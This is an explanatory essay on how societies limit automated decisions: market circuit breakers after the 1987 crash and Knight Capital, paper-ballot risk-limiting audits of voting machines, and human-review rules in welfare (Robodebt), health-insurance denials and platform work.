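A rule can require a person to review an automated credit refusal, but computers on a stock exchange place far more orders than anyone could review. Exchanges and regulators have therefore mostly let computers trade without approval for each order, and have set limits at which trading slows or stops. The first of these limits followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in a day.

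### Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage

Program trading means using a computer to buy or sell a large group of shares at once when certain conditions arise. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) counted any trade in a basket of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more as program trading, according to Finextra's *NYSE drops curbs on program trading*. Two program trading strategies got much of the blame for the crash.

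Despite its name, portfolio insurance was a trading method. Suppose a pension fund held $100 million in shares and wanted to limit its losses. A computer model calculated how much the fund should hold in shares and how much in cash at each price level. After a 3 per cent fall, it might call for selling $10 million in shares, and after a further fall it would call for selling more. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that many portfolio insurers instead sold futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was cheaper. They ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches. The computers of 1987 thus had less independence than the phrase "program trading" suggests, and much of the danger came from people who had committed in advance to following a rule.

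Index arbitrage exploited price gaps between futures traded in Chicago and the underlying shares traded in New York. When futures were cheap relative to the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares.

Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage were each reasonable for a single firm, but together they could form a loop. When share prices fell, portfolio insurers sold futures, which made futures cheap. Arbitrageurs then sold shares in New York, share prices fell again, and the insurers' models signaled more selling. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes this "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

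### 19 October 1987

By the Friday before the crash, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost more than 9 per cent in a week, and portfolio insurers had not yet sold as much as their models prescribed. Some institutions guessed that the insurers had more to sell, and sold first.

On Monday morning, there were so many more sell orders than buy orders that many of the NYSE's specialists, the dealers responsible for trading in particular shares, did not open trading in their shares during the first hour. At 10:00, shares making up 30 per cent of the S&P 500's value were still not trading. The index was therefore partly based on Friday's prices and looked too high compared with the futures, which had opened on time and were falling fast. Arbitrageurs sold shares to profit from the gap, but because it was partly due to the old prices, they got much less for the shares than they expected.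 They then bought futures to cover themselves, which caused a brief rally.

Portfolio insurers then resumed selling, this time in both markets. One large institution sold $1.1 billion of stock in thirteen blocks. Shortly after one o'clock, news broke that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, had mentioned a possible temporary trading halt. Traders who feared that a closure would leave them unable to sell sold more. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies ended the day down 22.6 per cent, and S&P 500 futures fell 29 per cent.

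### How much of the blame belongs to computers

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the official inquiry chaired by former senator Nicholas Brady, concluded that portfolio insurance had contributed to the crash. It found that portfolio insurers made roughly 40 per cent of that day's futures sales, excluding those by market-makers. The SEC also blamed the strategy, partly because other investors could not tell how much more selling the models would require and so hesitated to buy.

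The futures industry and its regulator disputed the cascade theory. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, accepted that portfolio insurance had added significantly to the selling but called it only one of many sources. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that the theory described at most a short-term realignment of share and futures prices, which was a result of the broader market fall rather than its cause. Each institution was perhaps inclined to find less fault with the market it ran or supervised, but the CFTC's trading data supported its argument, since they did not show the pattern that a cascade required.

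The next day, shares began to recover after futures trading stopped at 12:15, and fell again when it resumed just after one. This fits the cascade theory, but one hour on a chaotic day is not enough to confirm it. The economist Richard Roll, however, pointed out in 1988 that share prices also collapsed in countries with little or no program trading. Robert Shiller surveyed market participants soon after the crash, and many told him they had reacted to falling prices more than to any news. They were following much the same rule as the portfolio insurers' models. The computers probably made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody has established by how much.

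### Curbs on programs

The NYSE adopted its first curbs on program trading in 1988. In their later form, the curbs applied once the exchange's composite index had moved about 2 per cent from the previous close. If the market was falling, index arbitrageurs' computers could still sell S&P 500 shares, but only at prices that did not push the stock lower.

A 50-point move in the Dow originally triggered the curbs. That was about 2.4 per cent of the index in 1988 but less than 0.7 per cent by late 1997. As a result, the exchange imposed the curbs 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). It switched to the 2 per cent trigger in 1999 and abolished the curbs in 2007. By then the exchange believed that the curbs did not affect volatility, and that restricting one automated strategy made little sense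 when there were so many others.

South Korea still has such a limit, called a "sidecar", which the United States also used until 1999. It suspends program orders for five minutes when futures on the main Kospi index move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, while orders from individual investors continue. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 activations on the Kospi by late September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. The exchange activated the sidecar again on 5 November, according to The Korea Herald's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

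On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until a market-wide halt stopped all trading. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' concerns that investors rush to place orders before the trigger and that blocked orders then arrive all at once. Shin Se-don, an economist, replied that the fall was an inevitable correction after the market had overheated. This defence is fair, because the sidecar is meant to slow the spread of selling from futures to shares and cannot make overpriced shares worth buying. But a five-minute pause in program trading evidently does little when people also want to sell.

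### Halts for everyone

The Brady task force recommended limits that would apply to the whole market, and exchanges adopted them in October 1988. Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, stop trading by both people and computers, so exchanges do not have to define program trading to use them. That may be why they have lasted while the NYSE's curbs on program trading have not.

The first market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Exchanges later shortened the pauses, and in 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. The Dow reached both on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after a 4.5 per cent fall, resumed, and then ended for the day after a fall of about 7 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges and trading firms, describes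 a consensus that the triggers were too low and that having the second so close to the first may have encouraged selling after the first halt. In 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with percentage falls, starting at 10 per cent.

Today's triggers, which date from 2012, depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. If it closed at 6,000 yesterday, they work as follows:

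| Fall | Index level | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 per cent | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13 per cent | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20 per cent | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

If the index falls to 5,580 at 10:00, trading stops until 10:15. If the index then recovers to 5,700 and drops back to 5,580, trading continues, because the first two halts can each occur only once a day. The next halt comes if the index falls to 5,220.

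During the pause, traders can look for the cause of the fall, consult clients, and cancel or enter orders, which wait in a queue. Staff at the exchanges and regulators stay on a shared conference call. Futures reopen after ten minutes to give an early indication of prices, and each share then restarts with an auction that matches the waiting orders. The halt ends after a set time, and nobody has to certify that the market is safe before it reopens. People get time to reconsider their orders, but a firm may leave its computer to resubmit everything.

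### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Official investigators traced the start of the fall to a fund's program that sold about $4.1 billion of futures at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price.

The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the fall never reached 10 per cent. Even if it had, the rules then allowed no halt at that level after 2:30. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover just afterwards. Five seconds is too short for people to deliberate, so the pause presumably helped by giving other programs time to place buy orders.

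Regulators lowered the market-wide triggers and added limits on single shares. Trades in a large company's shares must now usually stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, the shares can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 also requires brokers that connect computers to the market to block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker therefore cannot rely on fast-trading customers to check their own orders.

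Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, showed what happens without such controls. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still contained an old program, unused since 2003, and a setting in the new software switched it on. The part that told the old program when to stop no longer worked. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), on 1 August Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

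Staff at Knight had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, though nobody had designed the emails as alerts. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too.

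Knight broke a rule already in force, so the rule alone was not enough. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, still lists firms that let an exchange set their financial limits without their involvement.

### March 2020 and January 2016

The American market-wide halt had its main test in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, once within about a second of the opening. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices fell further after all four halts but never reached the 13 per cent trigger.

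The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members ran the circuit breakers or traded under them, and the calm may have had other causes, since the Federal Reserve was taking emergency action at the time. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found greater volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening, but also more trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concluded that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

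A halt can also cause the panic it is meant to stop, if traders rush to sell before it begins. China's experience is the usual example of this "magnet effect". From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the first pause that morning, the index reached the second limit within a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

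An SEC advisory panel later cited evidence that selling had intensified near the 7 per cent limit as traders tried to get out before trading stopped. The rule cannot explain the whole fall, because Chinese shares kept dropping that month without it. But its design gave traders good reason to hurry, because the limits were only two percentage points apart and the second stopped trading until the next day. American exchanges had abandoned a similar arrangement after 1997.

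In March 2020, by contrast, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, according to research for the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reported by John Lothian News. That is better evidence against a magnet effect than the working group's own argument, which relied mainly on prices continuing to fall after trading resumed. Neither finding applies to the 20 per cent trigger, which the S&P 500 has never reached under the present rules. Traders have little reason to rush out of the market before a 15-minute pause, but they may well do so before the 20 per cent trigger because it closes the market for the day.

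### Why nobody approves each trade

An approval rule would have required a person to agree to each of Knight's 4 million trades. At five seconds per trade, that would have taken one employee about 230 days without a break. Approving the 212 customer orders would have been easy, but it would not have caught the fault, because those orders were fine and the fault arose afterwards.

An automatic halt avoids this problem because it doesn't check individual decisions, so a faulty program can ruin its owner or move a share by 4 per cent without triggering a halt. The threshold measures only the size of a move, so it treats a software fault and a justified reaction to terrible news alike. Exchanges can tolerate mistaken halts because they already close every night, and a seller who has to wait 15 minutes usually loses little. A halt would do much more harm if stopping were dangerous, as it is for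 an aircraft in flight.

### AI trading agents

AI agents that trade for ordinary customers have raised the question of whether these limits are enough. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its views on agents at retail brokers, citing investor protection and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October on whether and how its rules apply to autonomous agents trading on someone's behalf. CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). As of early December, neither agency appears to have adopted a rule specifically for such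 agents.

Existing limits cover much of what AI agents do in the stock market. A broker must block an order that exceeds its capital limits, whether a person, a simple formula or an AI agent produced it, and a market-wide halt stops trading by all three. These rules protect brokers and markets, but an agent could still lose a customer's savings through many small, correctly priced trades without coming near any threshold. An automatic halt would help that customer only if someone set one for the account.

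## Voting machines: why paper and hand counts outrank the computer

Knight Capital discovered its software fault within an hour because the firm was losing money, but a fault in a vote-counting program can go unnoticed forever. Ballots are secret, so nobody can check a total by asking people how they voted, and a wrong total looks much like a right one. In 2003 a computer in Schaerbeek, a district of Brussels, gave a candidate 4,096 extra votes, and officials noticed only because the result was impossibly high. The surplus was a power of two, which suggested that a single bit in the computer's memory had flipped. A flip in a lower bit might have added only 256 votes, and probably nobody would have questioned the result.

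Computers count much faster than people and don't get tired, but an undetected error could decide who wins an election. Germany and most American states therefore let computers count votes only if people can check the result against a record the computer does not control.

### The German ruling of 2009

About two million Germans voted in the 2005 parliamentary election on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel, and the computer stored their votes only on a memory module. After the polls closed, the computer printed the totals, and a recount meant reading the same module again.

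Two voters challenged the election. By then Dutch campaigners and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had examined a very similar Nedap model and found that someone with brief training could swap its program chips in under five minutes. The Dutch government responded with a moratorium on voting machines, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap voting computers failed this test, as did the regulation that allowed them. The court found no sign of miscounting or tampering and let the election result stand. It ruled against the machines because voters and polling staff could not have detected such problems.

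The interior ministry had argued that official testing, seals and secure storage gave enough protection. The court replied that only specialists can evaluate such tests, which take place long before election day. It added that even publishing the source code would help little. It also rejected speed as a justification, because the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close and German hand counts usually produce one within hours.

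The court somewhat overstated the security of paper ballots when it called fraud with them "virtually impossible" under the existing rules, or at least difficult and risky, since people have rigged many paper elections. Its argument about scale is stronger. A dishonest counter can usually falsify votes at only one polling station, while one altered program can falsify them on every machine that runs it.

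The ruling still allows a machine to count votes if it also prints each one on paper for the voter to check, or if it scans a ballot that the voter has marked. Even so, Germany has not used voting machines in a federal election since 2005.

### Software independence

The United States had gone further towards paperless voting. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress paid states to replace punch-card machines, and many counties bought touchscreens that kept no paper record. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. A confusing screen layout was the most likely cause, but the machines had kept no paper record that could settle the question.

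In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the federal standards institute NIST, proposed requiring voting systems to be software-independent. Their paper, *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, defines a system as software-independent if a hidden fault or alteration in its program cannot change the result without leaving evidence that someone can find. A stronger version also requires that officials be able to correct the result without rerunning the election. Paper ballots that voters have checked can meet both versions because officials can count them by hand.

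Software independence differs from the German requirement. Some cryptographic voting systems are software-independent without paper, but they would probably fail in Germany because a citizen would need considerable mathematics to check them.

A federal advisory committee narrowly rejected the proposal in December 2006, a decision that Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006) lamented, but within days the committee accepted a version for new machines. The principle is now part of the federal guidelines for voting systems. The Election Assistance Commission unanimously adopted the current version of the guidelines in 2021. Federal law doesn't require states to follow them, but some states' own rules do, according to Ballotpedia's *Election Assistance Commission*.

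### How 600 ballots can confirm an election

Paper ballots are little use as a safeguard if nobody checks them, but counting them all by hand removes most of the advantage of using a computer. A risk-limiting audit checks only as many ballots as necessary. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the computer's.

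The best-known method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*. Suppose the computer reports that Adams beat Baker by 55 per cent to 45. The officials start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot that is for Adams and by 0.9 for each one for Baker. These multipliers are the reported shares divided by one half, the share each would have in a tie. If the sample contains *a* ballots for Adams and *b* for Baker, the audit stops and confirms Adams once

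1.1^*a* × 0.9^*b* ≥ 1/α

where α is the risk limit. At a limit of 5 per cent, the score must reach 20.

Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome before it becomes final. To see why requiring a score of 20 guarantees a risk limit of 5 per cent, suppose the race was really a tie, which is the hardest wrong result to detect. Each ballot is then equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, because otherwise the game would be profitable on average. If Baker actually won, the chance of wrongly confirming Adams is even lower.

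An audit's risk limit is different from the chance that the wrong candidate has won. If computers hardly ever name the wrong winner, a result confirmed under a 5 per cent risk limit has far less than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

The expected sample size depends on how fast the score grows when the report is right. On average, each ballot adds 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.00501, to the logarithm of the score. The target is ln 20, or about 2.996, and dividing one by the other gives about 598 ballots. The published formula, which *RAIRE* (2019) reproduces, adds a little because the score usually overshoots the target slightly. For a winner with share *p* in a two-candidate race, it is

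*n* ≈ [ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2*p*)] ÷ [*p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2 − 2*p*)]

The full formula gives 608 ballots. *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) offers a shortcut, 2 ln(1/α)/*m*², where α is the risk limit and *m* is the winner's margin, which gives 599. For a 55–45 race at a 10 per cent risk limit, the full formula gives 469, matching the tables in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020).

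| Reported result | Average sample at 5 per cent risk (from the formula) | Average sample at 10 per cent risk (published) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60–40 | 153 | 119 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 469 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | about 11,600 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | about 46,000 |

Closer races require much larger samples of ballots because the winner's lead in the sample has to be distinguishable from chance. In a sample of 600 from a 55–45 race, the winner should lead by about 60 votes, while chance typically shifts the lead by about 25. If the true margin is one point, the expected lead is only 6 votes, too small to distinguish from chance. The expected lead grows in proportion to the sample size, but the variation due to chance grows only with its square root, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots needed. The total number of votes cast hardly matters, so 600 ballots are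 as informative about a state as about a city.

These sizes are averages. At the 10 per cent limit, half of the audits of a correctly reported 55–45 race would end within 332 ballots, but one in a hundred would need more than 2,155. BRAVO can also lead to an unnecessary full count if the computer reports the right winner but overstates the margin. In Rivest's example, the computer reports 70–30 when the true result is 60–40, and officials would probably end up examining all 50,000 ballots.

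In November 2020, Georgia had to audit a presidential race in which Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point. Officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. They confirmed Biden's win and also found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out, mostly through human error.

Better methods have since reduced the work. If the scanner keeps a record of how it read each ballot, officials can sample ballots and compare each with its record. If they find no discrepancies, they need to check about 60 ballots in a 55–45 race, or about 600 in a one-point race, to meet a 5 per cent risk limit. Georgia's 2022 audit checked whole batches and tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

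### Costs and objections

Counting every ballot by hand is slower and costlier than using scanners, and research has found it more prone to error, according to ABC News' *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). German officials can count by hand because a federal ballot has only two votes, while an American ballot may have dozens of contests. People auditing ballots also make mistakes, but a small sample gives them time to read each ballot twice, with observers from both parties watching.

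It is harder to establish whether the paper shows what the voter wanted. Many voters with disabilities cannot mark a ballot by hand, and federal law requires at least one accessible voting system in every polling place. This is usually a ballot-marking device, which presents the choices on a screen or by audio and prints a completed ballot. Some counties provide them for all voters.

Stark's *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020) warns that most voters evidently do not check the printout. If a voter does report an error, polling staff cannot tell whether the voter or the device made it. An audit of wrongly printed ballots would confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, therefore favour hand-marked ballots for voters who can mark them. That leaves disabled voters with the less reliable record, and a blind voter needs a second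 device to read the printout aloud. If only one or two people at a polling place use the device, their votes may also be hard to keep secret.

Statistical audits have a weakness under the German standard. Anyone can watch an official draw a ballot and read it out, but few people can explain why 600 ballots are enough. The German court did not decide whether checking a sample would satisfy its rule. A full hand count plainly would, so an audit is easier to defend if losing candidates can demand a full count.

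### Barcodes and the rules up to 2026

Some ballot-marking devices print the voter's choices twice, as text and as a barcode or QR code, and the scanner counts only the code. Hundreds of counties in 19 states use such systems, and Georgia, South Carolina and Delaware use them statewide. Counties that use the codes say the codes make counting faster without making it less accurate (Votebeat, 2025). But voters cannot read the code, so they cannot check the part of the ballot that the scanner counts. An audit can catch a mismatch between the text and the code if people read the text, but rescanning the ballots only reads the same code again.

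In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to amend its guidelines so that they require a paper record voters can verify and prohibit counting votes from codes, except where disabled voters need them. The prohibition addresses a real defect, but the Constitution gives power over election rules to state legislatures and Congress. In January 2026 federal judge John Chun sided with Oregon and Washington against several parts of the order, including the instruction to prohibit certain machines (Votebeat, 2026). Trump fired all the commissioners in July, which left the agency without a quorum (Huseman, 2026).

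Georgia had passed its own ban on counting from QR codes, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but never found a replacement system. In June its legislators allowed the codes until January 2028 (Dukes (2026), in *Georgia election bill deadlines*). They also required hand recounts for statewide races that are among the top two on the ballot and have a margin within half a percentage point, except races for the US Senate and House. In October, less than two weeks before early voting began, the director of the state's election board still asked the Trump administration to prohibit QR-code counting (Groves (2026), in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*).

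Some activists want Trump to ban voting machines altogether (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Election skeptics are pushing Trump to ban voting machines*). A ban would remove a useful check on the people counting ballots, because comparing a hand count with a scanner's total makes dishonesty or carelessness easier to detect.

### Authority without reviewing every decision

Requiring a person to approve the computer's reading of every ballot would amount to a hand count. In a risk-limiting audit, people may check only 600 ballots out of a million and still have the final say, because the computer's total is provisional and the paper ballots take precedence if the two conflict. The number of ballots they check depends on how much evidence they need rather than on how many the computer has counted.

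Auditing paper ballots works because the voter's choice is on paper before the computer counts it, anyone can read it, and officials have days or weeks before the result becomes final. Credit scores can't be checked this way, because no document shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Sampling also protects the overall result, not each individual. An audit can correctly confirm the winner even if the scanner misread a few hundred ballots, and the error hardly matters to those voters because the same candidate won. But an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses still goes without the loan, even if the bank's computer is right about most people.

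## Benefits, medical claims and jobs: decisions reserved for a named human

Checking a sample of decisions, as election auditors do, would not help most people whom a welfare office, health insurer or employer wrongly turned down. Lawmakers have therefore often required a particular person, such as an official, a licensed doctor or simply "a human being", to be involved before a computer's output becomes a decision, but they have found it harder to specify what that person must do.

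### Robodebt

Australia began by giving computers more authority. Since 2001, its social security law has let the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which legally count as the department head's own. Parliament passed similar provisions for many other agencies with little debate. These provisions make an official responsible for each decision but don't require anyone to look at it. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, warned agencies against automating discretion and said computers should decide alone only where the law left no room for judgment.

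The Australian programme known as Robodebt began in July 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, it compared the income in tax office records with the wages people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. The tax figures often covered a whole year, but benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so Robodebt averaged the tax figures across fortnights.

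Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit, simplified from the real rates, is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit. The tax office has one figure for the whole year, A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

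| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per fortnight, first half of the year | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half | Nothing | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | A$500 | A$50 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights on the benefit | Nothing | A$5,850 |

Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs held years earlier, and averaged the income if it got no adequate answer. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government that set up the royal commission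 counted more than 500,000 victims.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no proper basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the following year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and that Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

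People who received a notice had a right to a review, and some won. Terry Carney, a legal scholar then on the tribunal that heard such cases, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to learn of the ruling. A right to review can therefore correct individual decisions without changing the program that produces them.

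A human decision-maker might not have prevented the harm. A clerk told to average the income would have arrived at the same A$5,850, and staff did much of the work by hand in Robodebt's early stages. The missing step was verification. The American matching law of 1988 would have required the agency to confirm how much the person had earned and when, and Robodebt got the timing wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two were specifically about automated decisions, and neither would reserve a decision for a person. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

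The government agreed to consider a framework and later consulted on one. In April 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that nothing had changed, and that new tools for aged care and disability support left staff little power to override the computer. Carney is somewhat more positive in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He thinks the reforms made or planned since the inquiry protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

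### Germany, France and Canada

Germany adopted a rule like the one the Australian council recommended, though probably without having that advice in mind. Since January 2017, its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. A computer may register a car if the papers are in order, because the owner is then entitled to the registration, but it may not decide whether a struggling business deserves more time to meet an order, because the law leaves that to an official's judgment.

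The general rule does not cover social benefits or taxes, which have their own, looser provisions. An authority may fully automate decisions in these areas unless something about the case calls for an official. In Germany, for example, if a taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated free-text box, the return is no longer processed fully automatically and an official has to read it.

The ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because calculating an overpayment is arithmetic once the income is known. Another German provision might have helped. It requires an authority that uses machines to take account of relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic process would not have found. This would have protected recipients who sent in payslips, but not those who never opened the letter.

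Under the French Constitutional Council's 2018 ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules, France's limit depends on the program as well as the decision. A French official must be able to explain the program, while a German official must be able to show that the decision required no judgment. The French ruling also relied on two other safeguards in the law. An authority may not use an algorithm alone to decide appeals made to it, and it may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for any decision if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret.

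Canada instead ties human involvement to the harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department fills in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, where the effects are slight and easily reversed, to IV, where they are very serious and permanent. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points, and a human must make the final decision.

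The Canadian scheme avoids wasting officials' time on trivial cases, and it covers systems that only assist a decision. But the department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire. A department planning a system like Robodebt might have scored its effects as reversible because it could refund mistaken debts. The directive's requirement that a human make the final decision also provides less protection than it seems to if officials simply confirm the output. Clerks in Polish job centres nearly always did so when software sorted the unemployed into categories.

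### 1.2 seconds per claim

American health insurers refuse to pay for treatments they judge medically unnecessary. Many states already expected a doctor to make that judgment in March 2023, when ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest insurers. Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

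Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken 20 hours at that average speed.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software did simple sorting and sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests, and that nobody went without care because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient still got the bill. Cigna had also estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so a right to appeal would have left most of the denials in place.

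California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. If the law had required nothing more, a Cigna doctor's signature might have satisfied it, since those doctors were licensed too.

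The law also requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds or without opening the file, so a doctor who releases a batch of unread denials has not made the determination the law requires, even if the doctor signed them. The competence requirement would also make it hard to assign one doctor cases ranging from allergy tests to heart scans. Regulators may inspect the software, so the insurer's own timestamps could become evidence against it.

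The law sets no minimum time, however. Two minutes might be enough for a vitamin test but far too little for a cancer drug, so a regulator would have to argue each case. The law also applies only to denials based on medical necessity, so an insurer might relabel some of them as coding errors or policy exclusions. Many large employers pay their staff's medical costs themselves, and federal law exempts most of those plans from state insurance rules.

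Insurers object mainly to cost and delay. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours, about the full-time work of 75 doctors over the two months. Insurers also say that software applies the same criteria to everyone, while two doctors may disagree about the same scan. These are fair points, but SB 1120 still lets insurers approve claims automatically. In June 2025 the industry promised real-time answers for most electronic approvals and a medical professional's review of clinical denials. Under the California rule, refusing a cheap test may cost more than paying for it. Insurers will then approve some tests that patients did not need, and premiums will presumably rise to cover part of the expense.

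### The European directive on platform work

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo assign work through an app, so blocking a worker's account stops that worker from getting jobs. Under the European Union's platform work directive of October 2024, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also covers any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, lets a company automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract.

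The directive also protects the people who make the decisions. A platform must employ enough of them and give them the training and authority to overrule the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection is unusual among boundary rules, and sensible, because employees who expect trouble for overruling the software will seldom do it.

The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day a suspension or dismissal takes effect, and a contact person with whom to discuss the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights cover employees as well as self-employed workers, which is how platforms classify most of their couriers.

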